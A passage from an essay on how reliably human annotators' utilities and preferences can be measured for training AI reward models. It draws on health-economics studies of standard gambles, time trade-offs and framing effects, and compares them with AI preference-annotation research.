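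In earlier studies that Moolla and colleagues also collected, kappa for choices ranged from 0.49 to 0.78, the ICC for rating scales ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, and the ICC for time trade-off was 0.84. These are much better than most of the figures in the table, and no method is clearly the most repeatable across the literature. Published retests may also overstate repeatability. In a systematic review cited by Crump and colleagues, only 26 of 74 studies that asked adolescents directly for preferences reported any check of feasibility, reliability or validity.

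Hiring experts might not help. The obstetric professionals in the Dutch study were less consistent than the patients and laypeople with every method (0.61 for the rating scale, 0.24 for the time trade-off and 0.15 for choices). They knew more about the outcomes, but none of them had specific expertise in valuing health.

### Values in an impossible order

Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, asked 407 Koreans to value liver conditions ranging from chronic hepatitis to untreatable cancer. At least once, 84 people valued a more severe condition above a milder one when using a rating scale, compared with 125 when using the standard gamble. Ock and colleagues conclude that the public finds the gamble harder to understand.

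That may be true, but these numbers don't show it. Each person rated four conditions on the scale but valued five with the gamble, which gave them ten pairs to misorder instead of six. If people were equally likely to misorder any given pair with either method, 84 inconsistent people on the rating scale would correspond to about 130 with the gamble, slightly more than Ock and colleagues found.

On average, people whose gambles were consistent valued chronic hepatitis B at 0.85 and untreatable cancer at 0.40. The inconsistent group valued them at 0.56 and 0.57, so its average answers didn't separate the two conditions. Ock and colleagues recommend using only the consistent answers. That gives wider gaps between conditions, but the widening is partly an artifact of removing the people who put conditions in the wrong order.

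People make more slips when they value more items. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, studied 1,296 people in China who each valued ten states from the EQ-5D-5L, a health questionnaire with five questions and five possible answers to each. About 44% gave at least one inconsistent value. Most of these people were inconsistent on only a few pairs, about one in eighteen on average, but 74 were severely inconsistent.

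Some patients who give inconsistent utilities also seem unsure of their answers. In Cameron, Matthews and colleagues (2024), *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, 17 of 51 patients gave inconsistent time trade-off values. Of those 17, 41% said they would answer differently if they repeated the task, compared with 12% of the others. Cameron and colleagues didn't repeat the interviews, so we don't know whether these patients would have changed their answers. Another 11 patients gave every state the same value, so they passed the consistency check without distinguishing between lighter and heavier treatment. Several of them explained that they had a family to live for, which is a good reason to refuse to trade away years of life.

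### Better interviews, fewer impossible answers

In China, severe inconsistency depended partly on the interviewer. The risk halved for roughly every twenty interviews that the interviewer had already done, and one of the twenty interviewers had a risk about seven times as high as a typical colleague's.

In *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*, Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016) report that an automatic check flagged 59% of their first 98 interviews in Indonesia as low quality. The check flagged an interview if the interviewer rushed the explanation, skipped the part about states worse than death or finished the ten valuations in under five minutes, or if the person valued another health state at least 0.5 below the worst one. The team discarded all 98 interviews and retrained the interviewers for a day, then checked the data every two days and sent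 each interviewer notes. In the next 168 interviews, the check flagged only 3.6%.

Most of the flags concern the interviewer's conduct, and the interviewers now knew what the report counted, so a large fall was to be expected. The fall in flagged inconsistencies is better evidence about the answers themselves, but it involved few interviews, from six (6.1%) to two (1.2%). *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population* reports a similar improvement across studies. In the first round of EQ-5D-5L valuations, at least 20% of the data had an inconsistency involving the worst state, compared with 6% in Germany, where the study used a revised protocol, intensive interviewer training and close monitoring.

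Chatbot annotators usually work alone at a screen, like the participants in the American and German online surveys. A developer who wants utilities may have to pay for something closer to an interview, at least at the start. In Indonesia, the interviewers' practice example grew from about 15 steps to 59 after the retraining. That would be a large overhead for an annotator who gives one quick amount per pair, but a small one for someone who will give thousands.

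### Repeated judgements of AI answers

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be chance.

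One might have hoped for more than 68%, since these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed judgements may have moved only to a tie, and a person answering at random would have matched less than half the time.

How unsteady is a person who agrees with herself 68% of the time? If she picks her usual favourite with probability $p$ on each occasion, the two choices match with probability

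$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. If we ignore ties and treat all pairs as equally hard, one in five recorded choices would then go against the annotator's usual preference.

The researchers responded by using only the "much better" judgements to train and test their reward model. That gives cleaner data, but it discards every weak preference. Utilities can handle weak preferences better, at least in principle. When an annotator reverses a comparison, the second record is the exact opposite of the first. But if an annotator says that one answer is worth 10 cents more than another on Monday and 10 cents less on Thursday, the difference has changed by only 20 cents, which hardly matters beside a pair whose answers differ by $6. So poor agreement on comparisons doesn't by itself show that utilities for the same answers would be unreliable.

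Ratings look steadier, though researchers have mostly repeated them after a short time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two AI answers were overall, in form and in meaning. Each annotator saw three pairs again in the same round, with the two answers swapped and at least twelve other items in between. Across the 24 repeats, annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. They agreed less with one another; two different annotators were within a point of each other only 78–84% of the time.

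This is encouraging, but the repeats came in the same round, and similarity is easier to judge than value. The same caution applies to the repeated scores in PRISM and the repeated probabilities from Collins and colleagues' annotators, since people probably gave most of them in a single sitting.

If annotators never judge the same item twice, developers can easily mistake an annotator's inconsistency for disagreement between annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for a model trained on the data and attributes most of the model's remaining error to ambiguous cases. But experts with the same preferences would also agree about 71% of the time if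 each picked the preferred report 83% of the time. A model that had learned those shared preferences would then match a single expert's choice 83% of the time, well above that ceiling. Asking some of the experts to judge the same pairs twice would have helped to distinguish inconsistency from disagreement.

### How much averaging repairs

If errors are random, a developer can reduce them by asking several times and taking the average. The calculation is short for the standard gamble in Beirut. With an ICC of 0.67, steady values account for 0.67 of the variance and errors for 0.33. Averaging three independent answers divides the error variance by three, to 0.11, so the reliability of the average is

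$$\frac{0.67}{0.67 + 0.11} \approx 0.86.$$

For a single-answer reliability of $r$ and $k$ answers, the general formula is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

| Reliability of one answer | Average of three answers | Answers needed to reach 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 (standard gamble, Beirut) | 0.86 | 5 |
| 0.46 (time trade-off, Netherlands) | 0.72 | 11 |
| 0.12 (worst state against death, Germany) | 0.29 | 66 |

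Asking the same annotator the same question 66 times is impractical, and the annotator would soon copy the previous answer from memory. The errors would then no longer be independent, so further repeats would add almost no information.

Averaging over different people is more practical, and it explains why group results are often excellent even when individual ones are poor. In Moolla and colleagues' survey, the ranking of health states implied by one person's answers correlated at only 0.26 with the same person's ranking two weeks later. But the average utility loss for each health problem differed by only 0.004 between the two surveys, compared with a typical loss of 0.08.

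AI papers often report the reliability of a pool of annotators, which can be mistaken for the reliability of each annotator. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average scores of nine annotators have an ICC of 0.996. The individual annotators also agreed closely, and their average correlation of 0.967 is high enough to account for that ICC. However, nine annotators with an average correlation of only 0.67 would still produce an average with a reliability of 0.95. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, split its human judgements into random halves and found that the overall preferences in the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the pooled preferences are reproducible, but it doesn't show whether any one annotator would make the same choices a week later.

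Asking one person the same question repeatedly brings the average closer to that person's steady value, while asking many people brings it closer to the group's value. If half of the annotators would pay $6 for the safer answer about the calf and half would pay nothing, the average of $3 may be very stable even though no annotator values the answer at $3.

Repeats also reduce the number of pairs that annotators can cover. Whitfill and Slocum's 25,000 judgements would cover only about 8,300 pairs if each pair needed three judgements, so a developer might reasonably prefer new pairs for training. Measuring reliability requires far fewer repeats. Repeating 500 of the 25,000 judgements would add 2% to the work and would estimate the ICC to within about 0.05 if it were around 0.67.

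Published studies in which annotators assign utilities to the same AI answers on two different days are hard to find. The clinical figures are only a rough substitute. Most of the clinical studies describe health states in a few standard phrases, whereas a chatbot answer can run to several paragraphs, and a reader may notice different things in it each time. On the other hand, the annotators' task may be easier in one respect, because they don't have to imagine their own death.

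A useful test would bring annotators back after at least two weeks, without showing them their earlier amounts, and report both how much the amounts changed and how often the preferred answer changed. It could also check whether the amounts add up. Someone who would pay $2 to have answer B instead of A, and $3 to have C instead of B, should pay about $5 to have C instead of A. The effect of training is worth testing in the same way. Purba and colleagues interviewed different people before and after the retraining, so their study can't show whether better-trained interviewers get answers that people would repeat.

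## Whether different ways of asking give the same utility, and whether the gaps can be corrected

A person could answer one form of a question consistently and still give a different number when it is asked another way. The standard gamble, the time trade-off and the rating scale are all supposed to measure how good a state is, but their results differ, sometimes by enough to reverse the advice about the swollen calf. Economists have traced much of the difference to known habits of judgement and have worked out formulas to remove it. The formulas have done fairly well on averages, but there is little evidence that they give the right number for any one person.

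### One health state, several utilities

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) asked students in Rotterdam to imagine having a health problem from age 50 until death at 70. The worst of three problems had an average utility of 0.52 with the standard gamble and 0.39 with the time trade-off. The gamble also gave higher values for the two milder problems, by 0.09 and 0.10.

Rating scales often give the lowest values, as with the facial growths that people rated at 0.68 although their own gambles implied 0.91, but this isn't true everywhere. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008) pooled 27 studies in which the same people valued the same described states by rating scale and by at least one other method. Ratings were clearly lower than gamble values, by 0.23 standard deviations, but about the same as time trade-off values. The researchers attribute this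 to ratings depending on which other states are on the list. This pushes ratings up in some studies and down in others, so the errors shrink when many studies are pooled, while the gamble's high values don't average out.

### Why the gamble comes out high

The traditional explanation is an error in the time trade-off. Its formula counts every year equally, but most people care more about the next few years than about distant ones, and the years they give up come from the end of their lives. Suppose the value of $T$ years grows in proportion to $T^{0.8}$. If someone would exchange ten years with a bad back for five healthy years, the formula gives a utility of 5/10, or 0.50, when the true figure is $(5/10)^{0.8}$, or 0.57. The gamble avoids this error because its healthy outcome lasts as long as the imperfect state. But the error may be small. In *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, van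 der Pol and Roux found that adjusting for people's preference for earlier years changed the values by only about 0.03 on average.

Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities* that curvature explains only part of the difference between the two methods, because people also depart from expected utility in three ways that affect the methods differently.

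Probability weighting is one reason the standard gamble and the time trade-off give different utilities. People tend to treat probabilities below about 0.35 as larger than they are and those above it as smaller. Most answers to the standard gamble are well above that point. Suppose someone can't choose between the imperfect state and a 70% chance of a cure, but she weighs the 70% as if it were 55%. The state is then worth 0.55 to her, but the usual formula gives 0.70. The time trade-off involves no probabilities, so probability weighting can't affect it.

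Loss aversion raises the utilities from both the time trade-off and the gamble. People usually judge each option against the imperfect health state that the interviewer describes first. In the time trade-off, they lose years and gain health, and they give up fewer years because the loss weighs more than the gain. In the gamble, death is the loss and the cure is the gain, so they demand a better chance of the cure before they accept.

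People also give more weight to the quantity they are asked to answer in, which psychologists call scale compatibility. The answer to a time trade-off is a number of years, so people put more weight on years and give up fewer of them, which raises the recorded utility. The answer to a gamble is a probability, but the question involves three probabilities. Attention to the certainty of the imperfect state or to the chance of death raises the recorded utility, while attention to the chance of a cure lowers it, so the net effect on the gamble could go either way.

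| Source of error | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curved utility for length of life | None | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | None |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Too high |

The gamble's errors therefore mostly make utilities too high, while those of the time trade-off may partly cancel out. This could explain why time trade-off values matched people's other choices about health better than gamble values did in several studies, which the traditional account can't explain. It also means that correcting the time trade-off for curvature alone could make it less accurate, by removing the one error that offsets the others. Bleichrodt adds that the errors run in these directions on average, but individuals vary a lot.

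It is doubtful that the errors cancel. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) measured the curvature of 43 people's utility for life years and corrected their time trade-offs for it. The average values hardly changed, because some people's utility curved one way and some the other. Since curvature lowered the values so little, van Osch and colleagues concluded that time trade-off values are probably too high as well, though less so than standard gamble values. They measured curvature with 50–50 gambles and assumed expected utility in the analysis, so probability weighting could have distorted the correction.

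### Methods that disagree with themselves

If loss aversion matters, reversing the time trade-off should change the result. Suppose a woman says that 13 years with back pain are as good as 8 healthy years, which gives back pain a utility of 8/13, or 0.62. Later, an interviewer starts with the 8 healthy years and asks how many years with back pain would be as good. A consistent answer would be 13. But now the pain is the loss and the extra years are the gain, so a loss-averse person might ask for 16, which lowers the utility to 0.50.

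*A Consistency Test of the Time Trade-Off* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan, 2003) reports this test with students in Barcelona and Murcia. The reversed question gave lower utilities for periods of 13 and 24 years, as loss aversion predicts, but made no significant difference at 38 years. Curved utility for years can't explain the gap, because the two questions involve the same pair of options. Scale compatibility can't explain it either, because people answered both questions in years. The result matters for health economics because many studies use a period of only ten years. Two other teams tried similar tests. One found no systematic inconsistency, and the other had mixed results.

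The standard gamble has the same problem. In 1982, Hilary Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues reported that its values depend on which outcomes are in the gamble, although under expected utility they shouldn't. Suppose a person values a mild state at 0.80 and a severe state at 0.40, both in gambles between full health and death. She should then be indifferent between the mild state and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of full health and a one-third chance of the severe state, since $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.40 = 0.80$. If she requires a different chance of full health, the two gambles give different utilities for the mild state.

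*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five versions of the gamble that should all give the same utility. Economics students answered one version per session, with sessions at least a week apart. The answers below are medians for a state with some pain, anxiety and trouble walking. The utilities are calculated from those medians, assuming every year counts equally.

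| Question | Median answer | Implied utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What chance of 13 healthy years, with death otherwise, is as good as 13 years in the state? | 58% | 0.58 |
| How many years in the state are as good as that gamble? | 17 years | 0.44 |
| At the same chance, how many healthy years must the gamble offer to match 13 years in the state? | 17 years | 0.76 |
| What chance of 13 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 13 years in the state? | 16% | 0.46 |
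| At a 35% chance of each, how many healthy years are as good as 13 years in the state? | 6 years | 0.46 |

A consistent person would have answered 13 years to the second and third questions, because both reuse the chance she gave in the first. The answers to the last two questions, in which both options are gambles, agree with each other. Other experiments also suggest that people depart from expected utility mainly when one option is certain. A developer who asks annotators about gambles might therefore do better to offer two risky options than a risky one and a safe one. The evidence for this is limited, since the answers no longer agreed once the researchers allowed for curved utility for years.

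### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In all these examples, the method changes the size of a utility. With simple bets for money, it can change which option comes out ahead. This pair comes from Grether and Plott's 1979 experiment:

- The safer bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

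The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this preference reversal in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

Grether and Plott found that people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70% of the time when they played for real money. People who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 11% and 13% of the time. Scale compatibility explains this imbalance better than carelessness does. A price is an amount of money, so people who set one focus more on the $16 prize and less on the chance of winning it. If people were just careless, and equally so in both tasks, there would be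 as many reversals in one direction as in the other.

Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether later made the reversals less common, and attribute the pattern to the form of the response combined with some randomness in people's choices.

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators can't produce a reversal of this kind, because they look at both answers together and name one amount for the difference, which always has the same sign as their choice. But answering in dollars could still affect the size of that amount. An annotator might think harder about the hospital bill than about a night of worry, and undervalue the reassurance an emergency visit brings.

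### Correcting a standard gamble

If the errors are systematic, an analyst can try to work backwards from the answer to the utility. The usual correction relies on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. It works as follows:

1. Take the imperfect state, with unknown utility $u$, as the point from which the person judges gains and losses. Full health is worth 1 and death 0.
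2. The gamble offers a gain of $1-u$ with probability $p$ and a loss of $u$ with probability $1-p$.
3. Replace the probabilities with the weights people give them, $w^+(p)$ for the gain and $w^-(1-p)$ for the loss, and multiply the loss by $\lambda$, the strength of loss aversion.
4. The person is indifferent when the gain and the loss balance:

$$w^+(p)\,(1-u) = \lambda\, w^-(1-p)\,u$$

5. Solve for $u$:

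$$u = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\, w^-(1-p)}$$

If people took probabilities at face value and weighed gains and losses equally, the formula would reduce to $u = p$, the ordinary reading of the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this weighting function in 1992:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Their median estimates were $\gamma = 0.61$ for gains, $\gamma = 0.69$ for losses and $\lambda = 2.25$. For someone who is indifferent at $p = 0.90$, the 90% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.712 and the 10% chance of death a weight of 0.170. The corrected utility is

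$$u = \frac{0.712}{0.712 + 2.25 \times 0.170} \approx 0.65.$$

Probability weighting alone would lower the 0.90 to 0.81, and loss aversion alone would lower it to 0.80.

In the calf example, the correction changes the advice. Suppose an annotator had used standard gambles to value the emergency visit at 0.90 with a strain and 0.95 with a clot. The correction lowers these to 0.65 and 0.76, and the visit's expected utility falls from 0.91 to 0.67. Staying at home still has an expected utility of 0.80, so it becomes the better choice. A clot would have to be about 32% likely to justify the visit, compared with 9.5% before. The corrected values are hard to believe, because they make a wasted evening about a third as bad as an untreated clot.

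The correction changes values most near the top of the scale, where many outcomes of chatbot answers belong if the bottom is death. An annotator who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to avoid some nuisance gives the nuisance a utility of 0.999. The formula turns this into 0.98, which makes the harm nineteen times as large. The correction also enlarges random errors. If an annotator answers 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected utility changes by 0.11, more than twice as much.

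The formula also depends on what the person treats as the starting point, which nobody observes directly. If the person starts from death, they see only gains, and the corrected utility is $u = w^+(p)$. If they start from full health, they see only losses, and the corrected utility is $u = 1 - w^-(1-p)$. An answer of 0.90 therefore becomes 0.71 with gains only, 0.83 with losses only, or 0.65 in the mixed case.

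van Osch and colleagues tried all three on six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis. The gains-only version came closest to the time trade-off, and the mixed version fell below it. They nevertheless preferred the mixed version, partly because their instructions had asked people to imagine the arthritis as their present state. On that view the mismatch is further evidence that the time trade-off is too high. It could equally mean that the mixed correction goes too far, and nothing in the data decides between the two readings.

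### Whether the corrections work for individuals

The best support for the standard parameters comes from averages. In Doctor and colleagues' pooled data, correcting the gamble for probability weighting reduced its gap with the rating scale from 0.23 to 0.09 standard deviations. The mixed formula, which also allows for loss aversion, reduced the gap to 0.01 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.05). This agreement doesn't prove that the corrected gambles are accurate, because they would share any lasting error in the rating scales.

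Doctor and colleagues applied the formula to each study's mean instead of to each person's answer, which can give a quite different result. If half of a group answers 0.80 and the other half 1.00, the mean is 0.90 and the corrected mean is 0.65. Correcting each answer first gives 0.51 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.76. The researchers argue that the difference disappears as standard errors approach zero, but it depends on how much people's answers vary, and a larger sample reduces the standard error without reducing that variation.

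Lipman and colleagues went further and measured curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion separately for each student. Sessions took about 55 minutes. The researchers built up each person's utility curve through a series of choices between medicines, without assuming that it followed any particular formula. They corrected the time trade-off for loss aversion as well. If years count equally and a person keeps a share $t$ of them, the balance of gains and losses gives

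$$u = \frac{t}{t + \lambda(1-t)}.$$

Someone with $\lambda = 2$ who would give up two years out of ten has a corrected utility of 0.67, not 0.80. These were the average results for 97 students:

| Health problem | Gamble, raw | Time trade-off, raw | Gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
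| Worst | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The remaining gaps were not statistically significant. When the researchers instead used standard formulas for the curves, still fitted to each person, gaps of about 0.1 remained. So the exact shape of a person's curve matters, and a developer who applied the standard formulas to annotators' answers would probably correct only part of the error.

The corrected values look too low. In the national figures, the Dutch public gives 0.88 to the mildest health state, which involves slight problems with walking and with usual activities such as work or housework. The students' time trade-offs gave it 0.67 before correction and 0.49 after. Lipman and colleagues think their young, healthy sample and the way they framed the questions explain some of the difference, and they call for more tests before anyone relies on the corrected values. Bleichrodt had also predicted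 that correcting the time trade-offs for curvature would raise the values, but it lowered them.

The students differed so much that no single set of parameters could suit them all. The median $\lambda$ was 2, but the middle half of the sample ranged from 1.00 to 3.52, and 12 people gave gains *more* weight than losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, correcting an answer of 0.90 gives 0.81 if $\lambda$ is 1.00 and 0.54 if it is 3.52. Measuring each person's parameters avoids this but adds measurement error, and for both methods the values for the mildest problem were more spread out after correction than before. The study reports only whether the two methods' averages agreed, not how closely each student's own two corrected values matched.

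The five versions of the gamble are a harder test, since one correction has to fix them all. Two health states and three periods gave 60 comparisons between versions. Under expected utility, counting every year equally, 44 of them showed a significant difference. Using Tversky and Kahneman's parameters reduced the number to 33, and using parameters fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15. Some of that last improvement must come from fitting and testing on the same data.

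A developer might reasonably correct an average over many annotators to compare it with averages from another method. Correcting one annotator's answer would require asking her an hour of extra questions, and the estimates would describe how she weighs gains and losses in years of life. Nobody has shown that she weighs gains and losses in chatbot answers the same way.

### Ratings and choices for the same AI answers

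AI researchers have found a similar problem with simpler questions. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated individual answers from Alpaca, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Separately, they compared pairs of the same answers and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and report that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of comparisons.

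In most of those disagreements, only one format produced a tie. Across 500 comparisons, the two formats gave the same verdict in 40.6%, only one gave a tie in 45.0%, and they gave opposite verdicts in 14.2%. Ties are likely on a seven-point scale when most answers get a high score, as they did here. The reversals are more worrying, because when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

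People also disagree with each other within one format, so even this doesn't show that the format caused the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1%, so switching formats made about as much difference as switching to another annotator.

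Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, separated the two effects better by having the same people use both formats. Thirty-three graduate students rated answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs. The 720 pairs came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harm. Two students judged each pair.

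| Comparison of verdicts | Same | Tie on one side only | Opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues: ratings against choices | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: same person, ratings against choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |

A student who changed formats contradicted herself less often than two students using the same format contradicted each other. Some of her contradictions would have occurred even without the change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated the same comparison after three days favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. The tasks differ too much to subtract one rate of disagreement from the other, but the change of format probably explains only part of the 40% of verdicts that didn't match.

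Ratings and choices agreed less well on the size of a preference than one would want from a utility. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the gap between a student's ratings of two answers with how much better she said her preferred answer was when choosing between them, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They found a correlation of 0.55. Only about a quarter of the items on which two students disagreed badly in one format were also a problem in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and choices may measure related but different things.

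The study also casts doubt on the common belief that choices are more reliable than ratings. Chance-corrected agreement between students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices graded by strength. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a later study on a different subject, suggests instead that choices are more reliable. Experts judged how attractive designs or images were, and their individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. The raters used the scale very differently. One gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, and another to 81%.

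AI judges have this problem too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared language models' direct scores with their choices between two answers, and found widespread conflicts in every model, especially on harder questions. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models that score one answer at a time tend to give high scores. They often gave the better answer in a pair more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less, so ties were frequent.

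The format can also affect which trained model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people compared the picks with answers from another OpenAI model. When people chose between the answers, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. The large lead of the model trained on choices disappeared, though the reversal in order is small enough to be chance.

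No formula like the one for gambles exists for these formats. Where a rating scale was too coarse to separate two answers, a finer scale or a direct comparison could recover the difference. But when an annotator rates one answer higher and then chooses the other, a developer has to decide which judgement to believe, and can't do so from the rating and the choice alone.

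## Whether wording, anchors and context shift utilities

Even when the question format stays the same, annotators' utilities can change with the words used to describe the outcomes, a number the annotator has just seen, or the other items on the page. These changes do damage when they raise some amounts more than others. If every annotator doubled every amount, the developer would end up with the same chatbot.

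### One operation, described by survivors or by deaths

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reprint the figures:

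| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people who read about survivors chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. They think a fall in the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing looks bigger than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) gives the shares as 25% and 42%. The figures probably differ because Tversky and Kahneman's cover 583 people, about half of the original sample. McNeil and colleagues also varied whether people saw the treatments' names and whether they read probabilities or life expectancies, and both changes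 affected the choices.

Wording can change utilities substantially. If a developer applied the Bradley–Terry formula to Tversky and Kahneman's percentages, surgery would lead radiation by 1.5 points under the survival wording but by only 0.24 under the mortality wording, even though the treatments and statistics are the same.

Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students with statistical training, than among patients. *Puzzle Surgery or Radiation*, a teaching page that retells the experiment, says that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about deaths. Personal experience may help more than training. In Woodhead's study, older adults were less likely to show the effect if they had given or received care, or knew someone with cancer.

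Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments on medical wording, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival. Real decisions may be less sensitive. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied breast cancer treatment decisions by 100 patients and their physicians and found no significant link between the wording and the choice. But the wording varied little, because the physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar ways.

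### A preference that moved, or a sum that went wrong?

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspect that many people misread the mortality version. Its figures are running totals, so the 32 deaths after one year include the 10 during surgery. Someone who adds up all three figures gets 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation, and concludes that radiation saves lives. The true five-year totals are 66 for surgery and 78 for radiation. One participant in Milan added the figures this way, noticed they came to more than 100 patients, and chose radiation anyway.

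The researchers first repeated the original experiment with 150 students, then reworded the figures for another 180. The new mortality version gave the deaths in each period separately ("22 more will have died by one year"), and the new survival version made clear that each group of survivors was part of the one before.

| Share choosing surgery | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
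| Tversky and Kahneman's figures | 82% | 56% |
| Macchi and Zulato, 150 students, running totals | 81% | 20% |
| Macchi and Zulato, 90 students, running totals | 64% | 22% |
| Macchi and Zulato, 90 students, separate deaths | 73% | 71% |

The framing effect nearly disappeared when deaths were presented separately. In a further test, 430 people all read about deaths. Of those given running totals, 52% said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those given separate deaths.

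The students in the first experiment were split equally between medicine, statistics and other fields, and the statistics students showed the largest effect. This suggests that hiring numerate annotators may not solve the problem, though with 50 students per group, the differences between fields could be due to chance.

Misreading probably doesn't fully explain the framing effect. Woodhead's younger and older participants still showed it when they read separate death figures for each period. The effect in Milan was also more than twice as large as the original, so the running totals may have confused these students more than they confused McNeil's respondents. Still, the experiments suggest an easy first step for developers, which is to ask annotators how they interpret the numbers before treating a change in their answers as a change in their values.

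### Decisions that look sensible one at a time

People can also make mistakes because they judge each item separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions side by side. In one, 84% took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better in every case. Only 3% chose that pair, although everyone chooses it when shown the combined figures.

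Annotators judge thousands of pairs separately, and training in effect adds their judgements together. The same annotators might reject the chatbot with the highest total if they could see its behaviour as a whole.

### A number from a social security card

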